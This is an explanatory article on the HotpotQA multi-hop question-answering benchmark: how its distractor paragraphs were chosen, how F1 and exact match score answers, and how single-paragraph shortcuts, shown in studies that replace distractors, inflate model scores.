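# What happens to HotpotQA scores when the distractor paragraphs are replaced, and what this shows about single-paragraph shortcuts

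## HotpotQA, its distractor paragraphs and its scores

Researchers use HotpotQA, a set of about 113,000 questions on Wikipedia articles, to test whether a program can combine facts from two texts. In one of its two standard formats, the program receives a question and ten short paragraphs. Two of these, the gold paragraphs, together contain the evidence for the answer. The other eight, called distractors, only make the gold paragraphs harder to find. A program that combines facts from the gold paragraphs should score about the same whichever eight irrelevant paragraphs surround them. But in *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring*, Min, Zhong and colleagues (2019) replaced the distractors and changed nothing else, and one model's score fell from 67 to 45 out of 100.

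The benchmark dates from 2018 and is still in use. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested three current language models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max) on 300 of its questions, and the models answered 81.2% correctly on average. *Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026), which studies debate between AI agents, also uses the ten-paragraph format in its experiments.

### Writing the questions

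In machine reading comprehension, a system answers a question using a text that comes with it. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, give the example of a passage on weather which says that precipitation "falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity". A reader has to find the right phrase and then see that "under" indicates a cause here, not a place. SQuAD has more than 100,000 such questions, and every answer is a span, a stretch of words copied from the passage.

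Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HOTPOTQA*, objected that a program can answer most SQuAD questions by matching the question to a single sentence. They wanted questions that require more than one hop. Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, define a hop as one step in a chain of reasoning. In HotpotQA, a hop means finding one fact. To answer a two-hop question, a program has to use the first fact to find the second.

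Two-hop questions are hard to collect. In pilot studies, Yang and colleagues gave crowd workers, people paid to do small tasks online, arbitrary sets of paragraphs and found that most sets allowed no sensible two-hop question. They therefore took the first paragraph of every Wikipedia article and recorded which other articles it linked to. If article A links to article B, the two are usually related, and a question can draw on that relation. Their example asks when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born. The reader must first work out that this is Thom Yorke and then look up his birthday. Yorke is the bridge entity, the person, place or thing that connects the two paragraphs, and questions collected this way are called bridge questions. Because many articles link to countries they have little to do with, the researchers restricted B to pages from categories they had picked by hand.

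About a quarter of the time, the collection procedure instead drew two entities from one of 42 lists of similar things, and the worker wrote a comparison question, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams. Yang and colleagues noticed early that some comparisons need only one paragraph. A reader who has only the Iron Maiden article can answer "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" They therefore also had workers write some yes/no questions that need both articles, such as whether the two bands come from the same country.

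For either type, the worker saw two paragraphs, wrote a question that was supposed to need both, gave the answer and marked the sentences that supported it. The label "bridge" refers to how a question was written, and the reasoning needed can vary. One bridge question asks which former member of the Pittsburgh Pirates had the nickname "The Cobra". The first gold paragraph lists Dave Parker among the team's former players, and the second gives his nickname. The reader has to check that one person meets both conditions, and can do so in either order.

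HotpotQA has 112,779 questions. Yang and colleagues sampled the work of the most productive question writers, found that some wrote mainly single-hop questions, and set aside 18,089 questions as mostly single-hop. They also separated out 56,814 that an existing model answered correctly with high confidence. Both groups went into the training data. The development set, on which researchers try out their models, has 7,405 questions, all from the hard remainder, and each of the two test sets has another 7,405. About a fifth of the development questions are comparisons.

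### Choosing the distractors

Only after the workers had finished did the eight distractors come in. Yang and colleagues selected them with TF-IDF, a standard method for ranking texts against a query, and used the question itself as the query. The method counts the words that a paragraph shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. In a common version the weight of a word $w$ in a paragraph $d$ is

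$$\text{tf}(w,d) \times \log_{10}\frac{N}{n_w}$$

where $\text{tf}(w,d)$ is the number of times the word occurs in the paragraph, $N$ is the number of paragraphs in the collection and $n_w$ is the number of paragraphs that contain the word. A paragraph's score is the sum over the words of the question.

One HotpotQA question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala protects. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that the collection holds a million paragraphs, and "naturelle" occurs in 100 of them, "protect" in 10,000, "name" in 100,000 and "the" in all. The weights per occurrence are 4, 2, 1 and 0. A paragraph about a nature reserve in a French quarry, with one "naturelle" and one "protect", scores 6 on these four words. A paragraph about an ape, with one "name" and neither of the rarer words, scores 1.

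The version that HotpotQA used comes from *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017). It also counts pairs of neighbouring words, so "Réserve Naturelle" can match as a phrase. Chen and colleagues built it to find articles that answer a question, and for 77.8% of SQuAD questions the answer appeared in one of the top five articles it returned. HotpotQA used it to find paragraphs that look relevant but are not.

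In the distractor setting, the program gets the two gold paragraphs and eight distractors in shuffled order. In the open-domain setting, which Yang and colleagues call "full wiki", it has to search the first paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, more than five million of them.

The workers never saw the distractors, so they could not write their questions with them in mind. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, point out that there is therefore "no guarantee" that a reader of the ten paragraphs needs both gold ones. They describe two situations in which a reader would not. A distractor might contain all the evidence by itself, but they found no such case, because a Wikipedia article on one subject rarely goes into the details of another. Or the eight distractors might contain nothing that competes with the right answer, so that part of the question is enough to identify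 it.

Yang and colleagues had checked for single-hop questions by a different standard, which was whether one paragraph held all the evidence needed for the answer. They read 100 questions from the development and test sets and judged that about 6% could be answered from one of the two gold paragraphs. The Cobra question counts as multi-hop by this standard, because the paragraph with the nickname does not establish that Parker played for the Pirates. But a reader can still find the right answer by looking for the word "Cobra" if it appears in only one of the ten paragraphs. The distractors affect whether this shortcut works, but not whether the evidence in a gold paragraph is complete.

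### Scoring an answer

HotpotQA has two scores for answers, both taken over from SQuAD. Exact match (EM) is 1 if the predicted answer and the correct one are the same string, and otherwise 0. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. The scoring script, *hotpot_evaluate_v1.py*, first normalises both answers: it puts them in lower case and deletes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". It then computes precision $P$, the share of the predicted words that occur in the correct answer, and recall $R$, the share of the correct answer's words that occur in the prediction, and combines them:

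$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Jiang and Bansal discuss a question about the footballer Kasper Schmeichel. It asks what an organisation called the IFFHS voted his father to be in 1992, and the answer is "World's Best Goalkeeper". Suppose a model predicts "World's Best Defender". Two of its three words are right, so precision is 2/3. Two of the three words of the correct answer are present, so recall is 2/3 as well, and F1 is

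$$\frac{2 \times \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{2}{3}}{\frac{2}{3}+\frac{2}{3}} = \frac{2}{3}$$

Exact match is 0. The prediction is plainly wrong and still collects two thirds of the F1 credit.

| Predicted answer | Correct answer | Precision | Recall | F1 | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World's Best Defender | World's Best Goalkeeper | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0 |
| IFFHS World's Best Defender | World's Best Goalkeeper | 2/4 | 2/3 | 0.57 | 0 |
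| chimpanzee | pygmy chimpanzee | 1/1 | 1/2 | 0.67 | 0 |
| the pygmy chimpanzee | pygmy chimpanzee | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1 | 1 |

An incomplete answer and a false one can thus get the same F1. The script gives no partial credit on yes/no questions, so a wrong "yes" scores zero. The score for a dataset is the average over its questions, usually multiplied by 100. When new distractors lead a model from a right answer to a wrong one that shares some of its words, exact match for that question falls from 1 to 0, while F1 falls by less than 1. The same change in behaviour can therefore lower the two scores by different amounts.

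Yang and colleagues' baseline model reached 58.28 F1 and 44.44 EM on the development set in the distractor setting. Crowd workers reached 91.40 F1 on a sample of 1,000 questions. When given only the two gold paragraphs, the baseline reached 63.58 F1, so adding the eight distractors lowered its score by about five points. That is a small drop for paragraphs meant to make the task hard, but the model also missed many answers without them, so the distractors were not its only difficulty.

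In the open-domain setting, the baseline's F1 dropped to 34.36. Nearly all of the loss came from bridge questions, where F1 fell from 59.09 to 30.42, while on comparison questions it fell only from 55.05 to 50.70. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to retrieval. A comparison question usually names both of its entities, so word matching finds both paragraphs. A bridge question doesn't name the bridge entity, because finding it is the first hop, so a search using the question's words can easily miss that entity's paragraph.

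### The bonobo question

The same weakness of TF-IDF affects the choice of distractors, as the question about the Lomako reserve shows. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) print the question with all ten of its paragraphs in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*. One gold paragraph describes the Lomako Forest Reserve in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and mentions that it was set up to protect the habitat of bonobo apes. The other describes the bonobo, "formerly called the pygmy chimpanzee". The question is meant to take two hops, from the reserve to the bonobo and from the bonobo to its old name.

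The eight distractors are about the quarry reserve in northern France, a commune in Provence with fossil beds, a wildlife refuge in Louisiana, a national park in Guadeloupe, a geological reserve on the island of La Désirade, the nature reserve of Saint Barthélemy, and two small islands nearby. The question asks for an animal's name, but no distractor is about an animal, though goats live on one of the islands. A reader can therefore find the only paragraph that describes an animal, take the former name it gives, and answer correctly without reading about Lomako.

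Every one of these distractors competes with the Lomako paragraph rather than the bonobo paragraph, because of the way they were chosen. The rare words in the question all relate to the reserve, so a search with those words returns other reserves. It does not return apes, for the same reason that it misses the bonobo paragraph itself, a failure Min and colleagues report. The distractors therefore make only the first hop harder, and a reader who skips that hop is not hindered by them.

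Such a route is a shortcut, a way to reach the right answer without the reasoning the question was meant to require. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) defines shortcuts as statistical correlations in the data that let a model do well without acquiring all the intended knowledge. A shortcut in this sense is a property of the data, so its presence does not prove that a given model uses it. A model that answers "pygmy chimpanzee" gets the same score whether it went through the reserve or straight to the ape. The cue can also be something other than the type of thing asked for. Jiang and Bansal note that in the Schmeichel question it is enough to look for "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992", since no distractor is about another person whom the IFFHS voted anything that year.

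The single-paragraph shortcut in the bonobo example would no longer work if the paragraph on the island with the goats were replaced with one on a second animal that also used to have another name. Two paragraphs would then describe an animal and give a former name, and the bonobo paragraph would not help the reader choose between them, because it does not mention Lomako. The reader would first need the other gold paragraph to learn that the reserve protects bonobos. (If the second animal had no former name, the shortcut would still partly work, since "formerly called" would occur only once.) Someone who already took both hops would notice no difference. The question, its answer and the two gold paragraphs would be unchanged, but the question would now need two hops instead of one. Min and colleagues conclude that whether a question needs several hops depends on the question and the evidence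 together.

The same applies to comparing the distractor and full-wiki settings. The first paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles include many animals with former names, so the type of the answer no longer singles out the bonobo. But a reader can answer the Iron Maiden question from one gold paragraph regardless of which other paragraphs are present, so changing the distractors will not make the second band's article necessary.

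The bonobo question does not appear to be a rare case. Min and colleagues also built a model that scores each paragraph separately and cannot combine facts from different paragraphs. It reached 67 F1 in the distractor setting, close to the best systems of the time. That result alone does not show how much the score depends on which distractors are present.

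## Models and people who see only part of the evidence

If a question needs two paragraphs, a reader who gets only one of them should fail to answer it. Several groups have tested this by limiting what a model or a person may read and counting how many questions they still answer correctly. The amount of text allowed ranges from none to nine of the ten paragraphs. A correct answer under such a limit may come from a shortcut, but it may also come from a guess or prior knowledge.

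### The question alone

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested a model without any of the paragraphs. They made a multiple-choice version of HotpotQA in which each question has ten options, the right answer and nine entities drawn at random from the documents. Their no-context model receives only the question and the options, and scores how well each option fits the question. It chose correctly 68.0% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. Two models that were also given the paragraphs scored only slightly higher, at 70.0% and 68.8%.

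The likely reason is that the wrong options are seldom plausible. If a question asks for a city and only one of the ten options is a city, a reader can answer it without the text. Chen and Durrett concede that their randomly drawn options may be easier than those of a well-made multiple-choice test. When they added more random options, all three models got worse, but the no-context model still scored about the same as the other two.

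Ordinary HotpotQA has no answer options, so the 68% does not apply to it. In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) ran the test in the usual format. A model reached 19.6 F1 when it saw only the question and 18.4 when it saw only the ten paragraphs. For models of that generation, memory and blind guessing therefore explain only a small part of a score in the high sixties.

Current language models score much higher than earlier ones when given no text. *LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine of them on HotpotQA questions without the paragraphs and found exact match scores between 26 and 41 out of 100. GPT-4o scored highest, at 41, and reached 69 with the text. In *GRASP* (Jenkins, Vinayak and Hu, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash scored 53.2 F1 without the paragraphs, only five points below the 2018 baseline model, which was given all ten.

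Both groups attribute this to memory. Fang and colleagues suspect that the models' training data included parts of the benchmark, though a model could also have learned from other text what people used to call the bonobo. The test cannot distinguish between a model recalling a memorised answer and one combining two facts it had learned. Weak distractors play no role in either case, since the test included no distractors. Anyone repeating the 2019 experiments on a current model therefore first has to find out which questions it can answer from memory.

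### One sentence at a time

Chen and Durrett also built models that read the whole text but treat every sentence separately. Their task was to pick a sentence that contains the answer. The simpler of the two models turns the question into a list of numbers $h_q$ and sentence number $i$ into another list $h_{s_i}$, and computes the score

$$S_i = h_{s_i}^{\top} W h_q$$

where $W$ is a table of weights learned in training. The sentence with the highest score wins. Since the words of one sentence never enter the score of another, the model cannot use a fact from the first gold paragraph to make sense of the second.

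This model found a sentence with the answer for 45.4% of the HotpotQA questions. A stronger version, which compares the individual words of the question and the sentence before it scores them, found one for 57.2%. Picking a sentence at random finds one 5.4% of the time.

One of their examples asks in which city the hotel company of the Oberoi family has its head office. The reader is supposed to identify the company as the Oberoi Group, then find that its head office is in Delhi. But the sentence "The Oberoi Group is a hotel company with its head office in Delhi" shares "Oberoi", "hotel company" and "head office" with the question. A model can pick that sentence by matching these words, without knowing how the family and the company are connected.

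Finding the sentence that contains an answer is easier than giving the answer, because a sentence may name three cities and the model gets full credit without choosing among them. Chen and Durrett acknowledge that their method can therefore overestimate what a single-hop reader could do, although they think such sentences are a minority. The scoring also counts any sentence that contains the right string, even one unrelated to the question. On SQuAD, where most questions need only one sentence, the stronger model reached 88.0%, compared with 22.1% for random picks. So a model that reads each sentence separately does worse on HotpotQA than on a single-hop dataset, but still much better than HotpotQA's designers intended.

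Chen and Durrett also compare the 57.2% with the 56.46 F1 of a standard model that reads all the text together. They suggest that the standard model may be doing little more than strong single-sentence reasoning. The comparison is weak because the first number is based on sentences found and the second on the wording of answers.

### One paragraph at a time

Min, Wallace and colleagues built a model that has to produce the answer itself, so its score is directly comparable with other HotpotQA scores. They call it single-paragraph BERT, after BERT, a language model trained on large amounts of general text, which they then trained on this task.

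The input is the question followed by one paragraph, with a marker between them. BERT returns a list of numbers for every token (a word or a piece of one). The model reduces these lists to a single list $m$ by keeping the largest value at each position, which is called max-pooling, and multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights $W_1$:

$$y = W_1 m$$

The model's output $y$ consists of four scores. The first three are for the possible types of answer, which are a stretch of the paragraph, "yes" and "no", and the model chooses the type with the highest score. If the answer is a stretch of the paragraph, a separate component chooses the most probable start and end. The fourth score, $y_{\text{empty}}$, estimates whether the paragraph contains no answer.

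The model does this once for each of the ten paragraphs, producing ten candidate answers and ten values of $y_{\text{empty}}$. Its final answer is the candidate from the paragraph with the lowest $y_{\text{empty}}$.

In the earlier question about the Lomako reserve, suppose with invented scores that the bonobo paragraph yields "pygmy chimpanzee" with a $y_{\text{empty}}$ of 0.1, the paragraph on the reserve yields "Bonobo apes" with 0.4, and the paragraph on the French quarry yields a useless answer with 0.9. The model answers "pygmy chimpanzee" because it has the lowest $y_{\text{empty}}$. When the model scored the bonobo paragraph, it had no access to the fact that the reserve protects bonobos. It scores each paragraph separately and compares the ten scores only at the end.

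The distractors matter in that last step. A new distractor cannot change the bonobo paragraph's score of 0.1, so it can replace that paragraph as the source of the answer only by scoring below 0.1, as a paragraph about another renamed animal might.

The way Min, Wallace and colleagues trained the model also favours skipping the first hop. They set the target for $y_{\text{empty}}$ to 0 for the paragraph with the answer and to 1 for every other paragraph. The Lomako paragraph is one of the two gold paragraphs, but it does not contain "pygmy chimpanzee", so in training a paragraph like it gets the same label as the quarry paragraph. This is usual, as 502 of 700 HotpotQA questions in *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) have exactly one gold paragraph that contains the answer.

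Single-paragraph BERT reached 67.08 F1 on the development set. On the public leaderboard of 4 March 2019, the top two distractor-setting scores were 69.76 and 69.63 F1, measured on the hidden test set. The two sets seem similarly difficult, since the 2018 baseline's scores on them were within a point of each other. Single-paragraph BERT may have done well partly because BERT was a stronger language model than some competitors used, but DFGN + BERT, which also used it, scored only 1.4 points higher.

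Trivedi and colleagues later repeated the test with newer language models and got a similar 64.8 F1, with only 20,000 training questions. They then applied the same method to MuSiQue, a dataset they had built by chaining single-hop questions and discarding chains in which a model could skip a step. The one-paragraph model scored 32.0 F1 on MuSiQue. The two scores are not quite comparable, because MuSiQue also has longer chains and more paragraphs, but when they left out the filter, the MuSiQue score rose to 59.2. Dataset makers can evidently keep a one-paragraph model from scoring high by filtering out questions that let it skip steps.

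In the same work, a model that reads all ten paragraphs together, trained on the full data, reached 78.4 F1 on HotpotQA. The gap between such models and those that read one paragraph at a time had grown from under three points in early 2019 to more than ten. Some of that growth may come from combining paragraphs, and some from better reading and more training questions.

### Five words of the question

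Min, Wallace and colleagues also cut each question to five words, starting from the question word, so that the Lomako question became "What is the former name". The model's F1 fell from 67.08 to 52.13, which means it kept more than three quarters of its score with incomplete questions.

The five words of the Lomako question still ask for a former name, and a model needs only that to use the shortcut. Another question asks which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. Its first five words, "What government position was held", don't mention an actress or a film, but a model can still look for a paragraph about someone with a government position.

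Some of the shortened questions reveal more than the type of the answer. For example, a question about the release date of an album by the band Poison starts with "When was Poison's album", which is nearly all the information needed to answer it. The score of 52.13 therefore reflects both matching by answer type and ordinary reading of short questions.

### Nine paragraphs out of ten

People can also answer bridge questions with part of the evidence missing. Min, Wallace and colleagues recruited graduate students in natural language processing and gave them 200 bridge questions from the development set. One group saw all ten paragraphs. For the other group, the researchers removed the gold paragraph that did not contain the answer, which for the Lomako question would be the paragraph on the reserve. The group with all ten paragraphs scored 87.37 F1, and the group with nine scored 82.06.

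A loss of five points is small for students who lacked half of the intended evidence. It is even slightly smaller than expected from the researchers' own count, in which 27% of bridge questions need both paragraphs. If the whole loss fell on those questions, the students lost only about 20 points on them and still scored about 68 F1 without the evidence they should have needed. Guessing probably explains some of that score, since a guess is right a third of the time when three paragraphs each mention a city. General knowledge, which the researchers did not test separately, may explain some of it too. Removing a paragraph also leaves fewer wrong answers to choose from. Different people did the two versions, so differences between the groups may have made the loss look larger or smaller.

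Large language models behave similarly when the text is incomplete. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a context sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definitive answer. They used another language model to sort questions by this criterion, including 500 HotpotQA questions with five retrieved paragraphs each. Across their datasets, the best models still answered 35 to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Many correct answers remained after they excluded the questions that a model could answer without any text, so the incomplete text must have helped somewhat. The sorting agreed with human labels in 93% of 115 test cases, so a few of the "insufficient" texts may have been complete.

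### Why one paragraph is often enough

Min, Wallace and colleagues read 100 bridge questions from the development set, each with its ten paragraphs, and sorted the questions by hand to find out what makes single-hop answers possible. They set aside 4 questions whose answers were wrong or ambiguous.

| Category | Share | Example, reworded | Could better distractors make both gold paragraphs necessary? |
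|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 27% | In which city is the university where Ralph Hefferline was a professor of psychology? | They already are |
| Weak distractors | 35% | Which government position did the woman who played Corliss Archer hold? | Yes |
| Redundant evidence | 26% | Which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures? | No |
| Non-compositional single-hop | 8% | When did Poison release *Shut Up, Make Love*? | No |

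In the Hefferline question, the distractors include several universities, so the reader has to know which one employed him. In the Corliss Archer question, only one of the ten paragraphs describes an actress with a government post, so the reader can find the right paragraph without learning who was in the film. A second such actress would make the paragraph on *Kiss and Tell* necessary, just as a second renamed animal would make the Lomako paragraph necessary.

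No distractor can make the Kaiser Ventures question require two hops. The company had one founder, so a paragraph that names him is enough to answer the question. The part about shipbuilding is a second description of the same man, which a reader can ignore. Adding paragraphs about other industrialists, or even other shipbuilders, would not change this, because none of them founded Kaiser Ventures. A model might still choose one of them, but that would be a reading error. The Poison question is simpler still, since a single sentence contains everything it asks about. Making either question multi-hop would require rewriting it.

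By this count, 69% of bridge questions can be answered in a single hop with the original distractors, which would drop to 34% with ideal distractors. In a sample of 100, chance can shift each share by about nine points in either direction, and the boundaries between categories depend on the researchers' judgement.

Most of the difference between these numbers and the 6% that Yang and colleagues found when they checked their own data comes from differing definitions. They checked whether one gold paragraph holds all the evidence. The category closest to that standard is the non-compositional group, and its 8% is not far from their 6%. By that standard, the Kaiser Ventures question is multi-hop, like the one about the Cobra.

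The 69% is close to single-paragraph BERT's score on bridge questions, 69.41 F1, only by coincidence. The model surely misses some of the easy questions and gets some credit on the hard ones by guessing between two or three plausible answers, a strategy that Min, Wallace and colleagues mention but did not test.

### Comparison questions

Single-paragraph BERT scores much worse on comparison questions, at 57.81 F1. Most of these questions have only two possible answers, so random guessing would get about half of them right.

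Min, Wallace and colleagues sorted these questions automatically, using rules about their wording. The largest group, 45%, compares quantities or dates, as in "Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively?" Answering that question requires both dates. The model scored 54.46 F1 on this group, and its small gain over chance could come from guesses, for instance that someone born in 1859 is more likely to be the older of two people.

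Another 36% of the questions need both paragraphs only in some cases. A reader can answer "Are Hot Rod and the Memory of Our People both magazines?" from the first paragraph alone if it describes something other than a magazine, but otherwise needs the second. The model scored 56.16 on these questions.

The remaining group, 17%, has the flaw that Yang and colleagues had noticed in the question about Iron Maiden and AC/DC. If a question asks which of two writers was from England, and the paragraph on Henry Roth does not place him there, the answer must be the other one. The model reached 70.54 F1 on this group. (The rules could not place the last 2%.)

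Distractors matter little for comparison questions, because these questions name both of their entities and so other paragraphs rarely contain a competing answer. Replacing the distractors therefore mainly tests bridge questions.

### Dividing the development set

A hand classification covers only 100 questions, so Min, Zhong and colleagues used models to divide all 7,405 questions in the development set. They trained three versions of the single-paragraph model only on single-hop questions, taken from SQuAD and from the part of HotpotQA that Yang and colleagues had set aside as easy. A question counted as single-hop-solvable if all three versions scored an F1 above zero on it. (Their footnote says "nonnegative", but F1 is never negative, so they must have meant positive.) This gave 3,426 solvable questions and 3,979 others.

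The table lists F1 scores on each part. DecompRC, a system by the same group, splits a question into sub-questions and inserts the answer to the first into the second, so it can use a fact from one paragraph when reading another.

| Model | All questions | Single-hop-solvable (3,426) | Others (3,979) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-paragraph BERT, trained on single-hop questions only | 56.27 | 87.21 | 29.64 |
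| Single-paragraph BERT, trained on all of HotpotQA | 67.08 | 82.98 | 53.38 |
| DecompRC | 70.57 | 84.31 | 58.74 |

The first row is partly circular, because models of this kind sorted the questions. The second row is more informative. A model that cannot combine paragraphs scored 53.38 on questions that were supposedly beyond single-hop readers. The label "others" therefore means only that three particular models did not all answer the question correctly, not that it needs two hops.

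Many of the 3,979 are probably comparison questions whose form was unfamiliar to those three models. BERT trained only on single-hop questions scored 30.40 on comparison questions, well below what guessing between the two named entities would give. Training on the whole of HotpotQA taught the model how to answer such questions, and probably also which cues tend to mark the answer among TF-IDF distractors. The threshold also wrongly classed some questions as "solvable", since one correct word from each model was enough.

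DecompRC beats single-paragraph BERT by 5.4 points on the 3,979 questions and by 1.3 points on the rest, as one would expect if passing the first hop's answer to the second helps mainly on questions that need it. But its 84.31 F1 on the solvable questions does not show how it reached those answers. It may have taken both hops every time, even where one would have been enough. The same goes for any model that reads all ten paragraphs at once. Single-paragraph BERT proves that a program can score 67 F1 without combining paragraphs, but not how another program reached 67 or 78 F1. To distinguish a model that takes both hops from one that skips the first, an experimenter has to change something that matters to only one of them, such as the distractors or one of the two facts.

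## Replacing distractors with other Wikipedia paragraphs

Min, Zhong and colleagues gave every question in the development set eight new distractors. They chose them with the original TF-IDF method but excluded the eight distractors that HotpotQA supplied with that question. They kept the questions, gold paragraphs and correct answers the same and did not retrain the models.

They also kept only distractors that left the correct answer unchanged. Otherwise, a new paragraph might have offered a second correct answer, and a model that chose it would have unfairly lost points. They do not explain how they checked this for 7,405 questions.

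The procedure doesn't target any particular shortcut. For the question about the Lomako reserve, the search would probably return more nature reserves, and the bonobo might well remain the only animal. If anything, the new distractors are probably slightly easier to dismiss, because the original ones had already taken the top places in the ranking and the paragraphs below them share fewer words with the question.

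The researchers tested two versions each of single-paragraph BERT, which reads each paragraph separately, and DecompRC, the system that splits questions. For each system, they trained one version on all of HotpotQA and the other only on single-hop questions.

### How DecompRC splits a question

One HotpotQA question asks which team the most valuable player (MVP) of the 2015 Diamond Head Classic, a college basketball tournament, plays for. The first gold paragraph names Buddy Hield as the MVP, and the second gives his team, the Sacramento Kings. DecompRC splits the question into "Which player named 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP?" and "Which team does ANS play for?", where ANS stands for the answer to the first question. After finding "Buddy Hield", it replaces ANS with his name and looks for his team.

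The grammar of the first sub-question is poor because DecompRC does not write new sentences. It cuts the original question at certain words and lightly edits the pieces. A BERT model trained for this purpose estimates, for every word $i$ and every cut $j$, the probability $P_{ij}$ that cut $j$ belongs at word $i$. With $c$ cuts to make, DecompRC chooses the positions $i_1 \le i_2 \le \dots \le i_c$ that make this product as large as possible:

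$$P_{i_1 1} \times P_{i_2 2} \times \dots \times P_{i_c c}$$

The basketball question needs three positions. Two mark where the description of the player begins and ends. The third marks the word "player", so that DecompRC can change "the player" to "which player". The researchers marked 200 questions of this kind by hand to train the model.

In the question about the Pirate nicknamed "The Cobra", by contrast, both conditions apply to the same man, so neither answer has to go into a second question. Min, Zhong and colleagues call such questions intersections, and DecompRC asks about each condition separately and combines the answers. For a comparison question, such as whether Emma Bull or Virginia Woolf was born earlier, it looks up both dates and applies one of ten fixed operations, in this case "which is smaller".

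The researchers read 200 development questions and judged 184 of them to be multi-hop. Of these, 47% were like the basketball question, 23% were intersections, 22% were comparisons, and 8% fitted none of the three types.

DecompRC answers the sub-questions with the version of single-paragraph BERT trained only on single-hop questions. This model still reads one paragraph at a time, but when it reads the paragraph on Hield, the question already contains his name, which came from the other gold paragraph.

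DecompRC divides each question by all three methods and also leaves it whole, which gives up to four answers. Another BERT model, the scorer, then estimates how likely each answer is to be right, based on the question, the answer and the paragraph it came from. DecompRC reaches 70.57 F1 with the scorer, but only 61.73 if it takes the answer with the highest confidence from its reader. Always choosing the best candidate would give 76.75.

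Training the scorer requires the correct answers to multi-hop questions, so the version of DecompRC trained only on single-hop questions has no scorer and relies on the reader's confidence.

### The scores before and after

| Model | Training questions | F1, original distractors | F1, new distractors | Fall in points | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-paragraph BERT | All of HotpotQA | 67.08 | 44.68 | 22.40 | 33% |
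| DecompRC | Single-hop and HotpotQA | 70.57 | 59.07 | 11.50 | 16% |
| Single-paragraph BERT | Single-hop only | 56.27 | 49.64 | 6.63 | 12% |
| DecompRC | Single-hop only | 61.73 | 58.30 | 3.43 | 6% |

All four models scored lower with the new distractors. BERT trained on all of HotpotQA lost a third of its score, far more than any other model. It had scored almost 11 points higher than the BERT model trained without HotpotQA's medium and hard questions, but with the new distractors it scored 5 points lower than that model.

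The reversal is probably larger on bridge questions alone. Comparison questions make up a fifth of the development set, and BERT trained on single-hop questions scores only 30.40 F1 on them, against 57.81 for BERT trained on HotpotQA. Min, Zhong and colleagues do not report the new scores by question type. If the swap left the comparison scores unchanged, BERT trained on HotpotQA would have fallen from 69 to about 41 F1 on bridge questions, and BERT trained on single-hop questions from 63 to about 54. That assumption is roughly plausible, because BERT's comparison score was only 5 points lower in the open-domain setting, which also uses different distractors.

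So most of what BERT gained on bridge questions from training on the full set depended on the original distractors. The researchers similarly conclude that the score of the single-hop version of DecompRC fell only slightly because it had no chance during training to exploit regularities in the multi-hop data.

But the two BERT models differ in more than their training questions. The single-hop version is an ensemble of three models, which the researchers trained with zero, two and four extra paragraphs per SQuAD question, while the other is a single model. They also randomly deleted some words from the single-hop training questions so that the model could handle clumsy sub-questions. Either difference might make a model less sensitive to new paragraphs. Neither is likely to account for the gap of almost 16 points between the two models' score drops, but nobody has separated these effects.

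Replacing distractors reveals little about comparison questions, so Min, Zhong and colleagues changed the questions instead. They automatically inverted 665 comparison questions, for example by asking who was born later instead of earlier, which reverses the correct answer. For each pair they counted the lower of the two F1 scores, so a model got full credit only if it answered both versions correctly. DecompRC averaged 55.80 and BERT 19.27. Random guessing between two answers would be right both times in a quarter of cases, and BERT scored less than that, so it probably often gave the same answer to both versions.

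### How a new distractor changes the answer

Single-paragraph BERT answers from the paragraph with the lowest $y_{\text{empty}}$, its estimate that a paragraph contains no answer. A new distractor can therefore change the answer only if its $y_{\text{empty}}$ is lower than the gold paragraph's.

The table extends the earlier Lomako example, again with invented scores. One of the new paragraphs describes an antelope that lives in a nature reserve and once had another name.

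| Paragraph | Answer BERT would take from it | Score with original distractors | Score with new distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonobo (gold) | pygmy chimpanzee | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Lomako reserve (gold) | Bonobo apes | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Quarry reserve (old distractor) | a useless phrase | 0.90 | absent |
| Antelope (new distractor) | the antelope's former name | absent | 0.05 |

Before the swap, BERT answers "pygmy chimpanzee". Afterwards it gives the antelope's former name, because the antelope's paragraph scores 0.05, lower than the bonobo paragraph's 0.10. BERT still finds "pygmy chimpanzee" in the bonobo paragraph and gives that paragraph a good score. If the antelope's paragraph had scored 0.15, the answer would not have changed.

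In general, let $g$ be the score of the gold paragraph with the answer, $h$ the score of the other gold paragraph, and $d_1, \dots, d_8$ the scores of the distractors. BERT answers from the right paragraph if

$$g < \min(h, d_1, \dots, d_8)$$

and a swap changes only the values $d_1$ to $d_8$. It can also help the model, if an old distractor had outbid the gold paragraph and none of the new ones does. The reported fall is therefore the difference between the losses and the gains.

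Even so, an average F1 drop of 22.40 points means that at least 22.4% of the questions, about 1,660, lost credit, because F1 on a single question can drop by at most 100 points. In nearly all of these, BERT must have taken its answer from a new distractor instead of a gold paragraph. The exceptions are questions where BERT had taken the right answer from an old distractor by luck.

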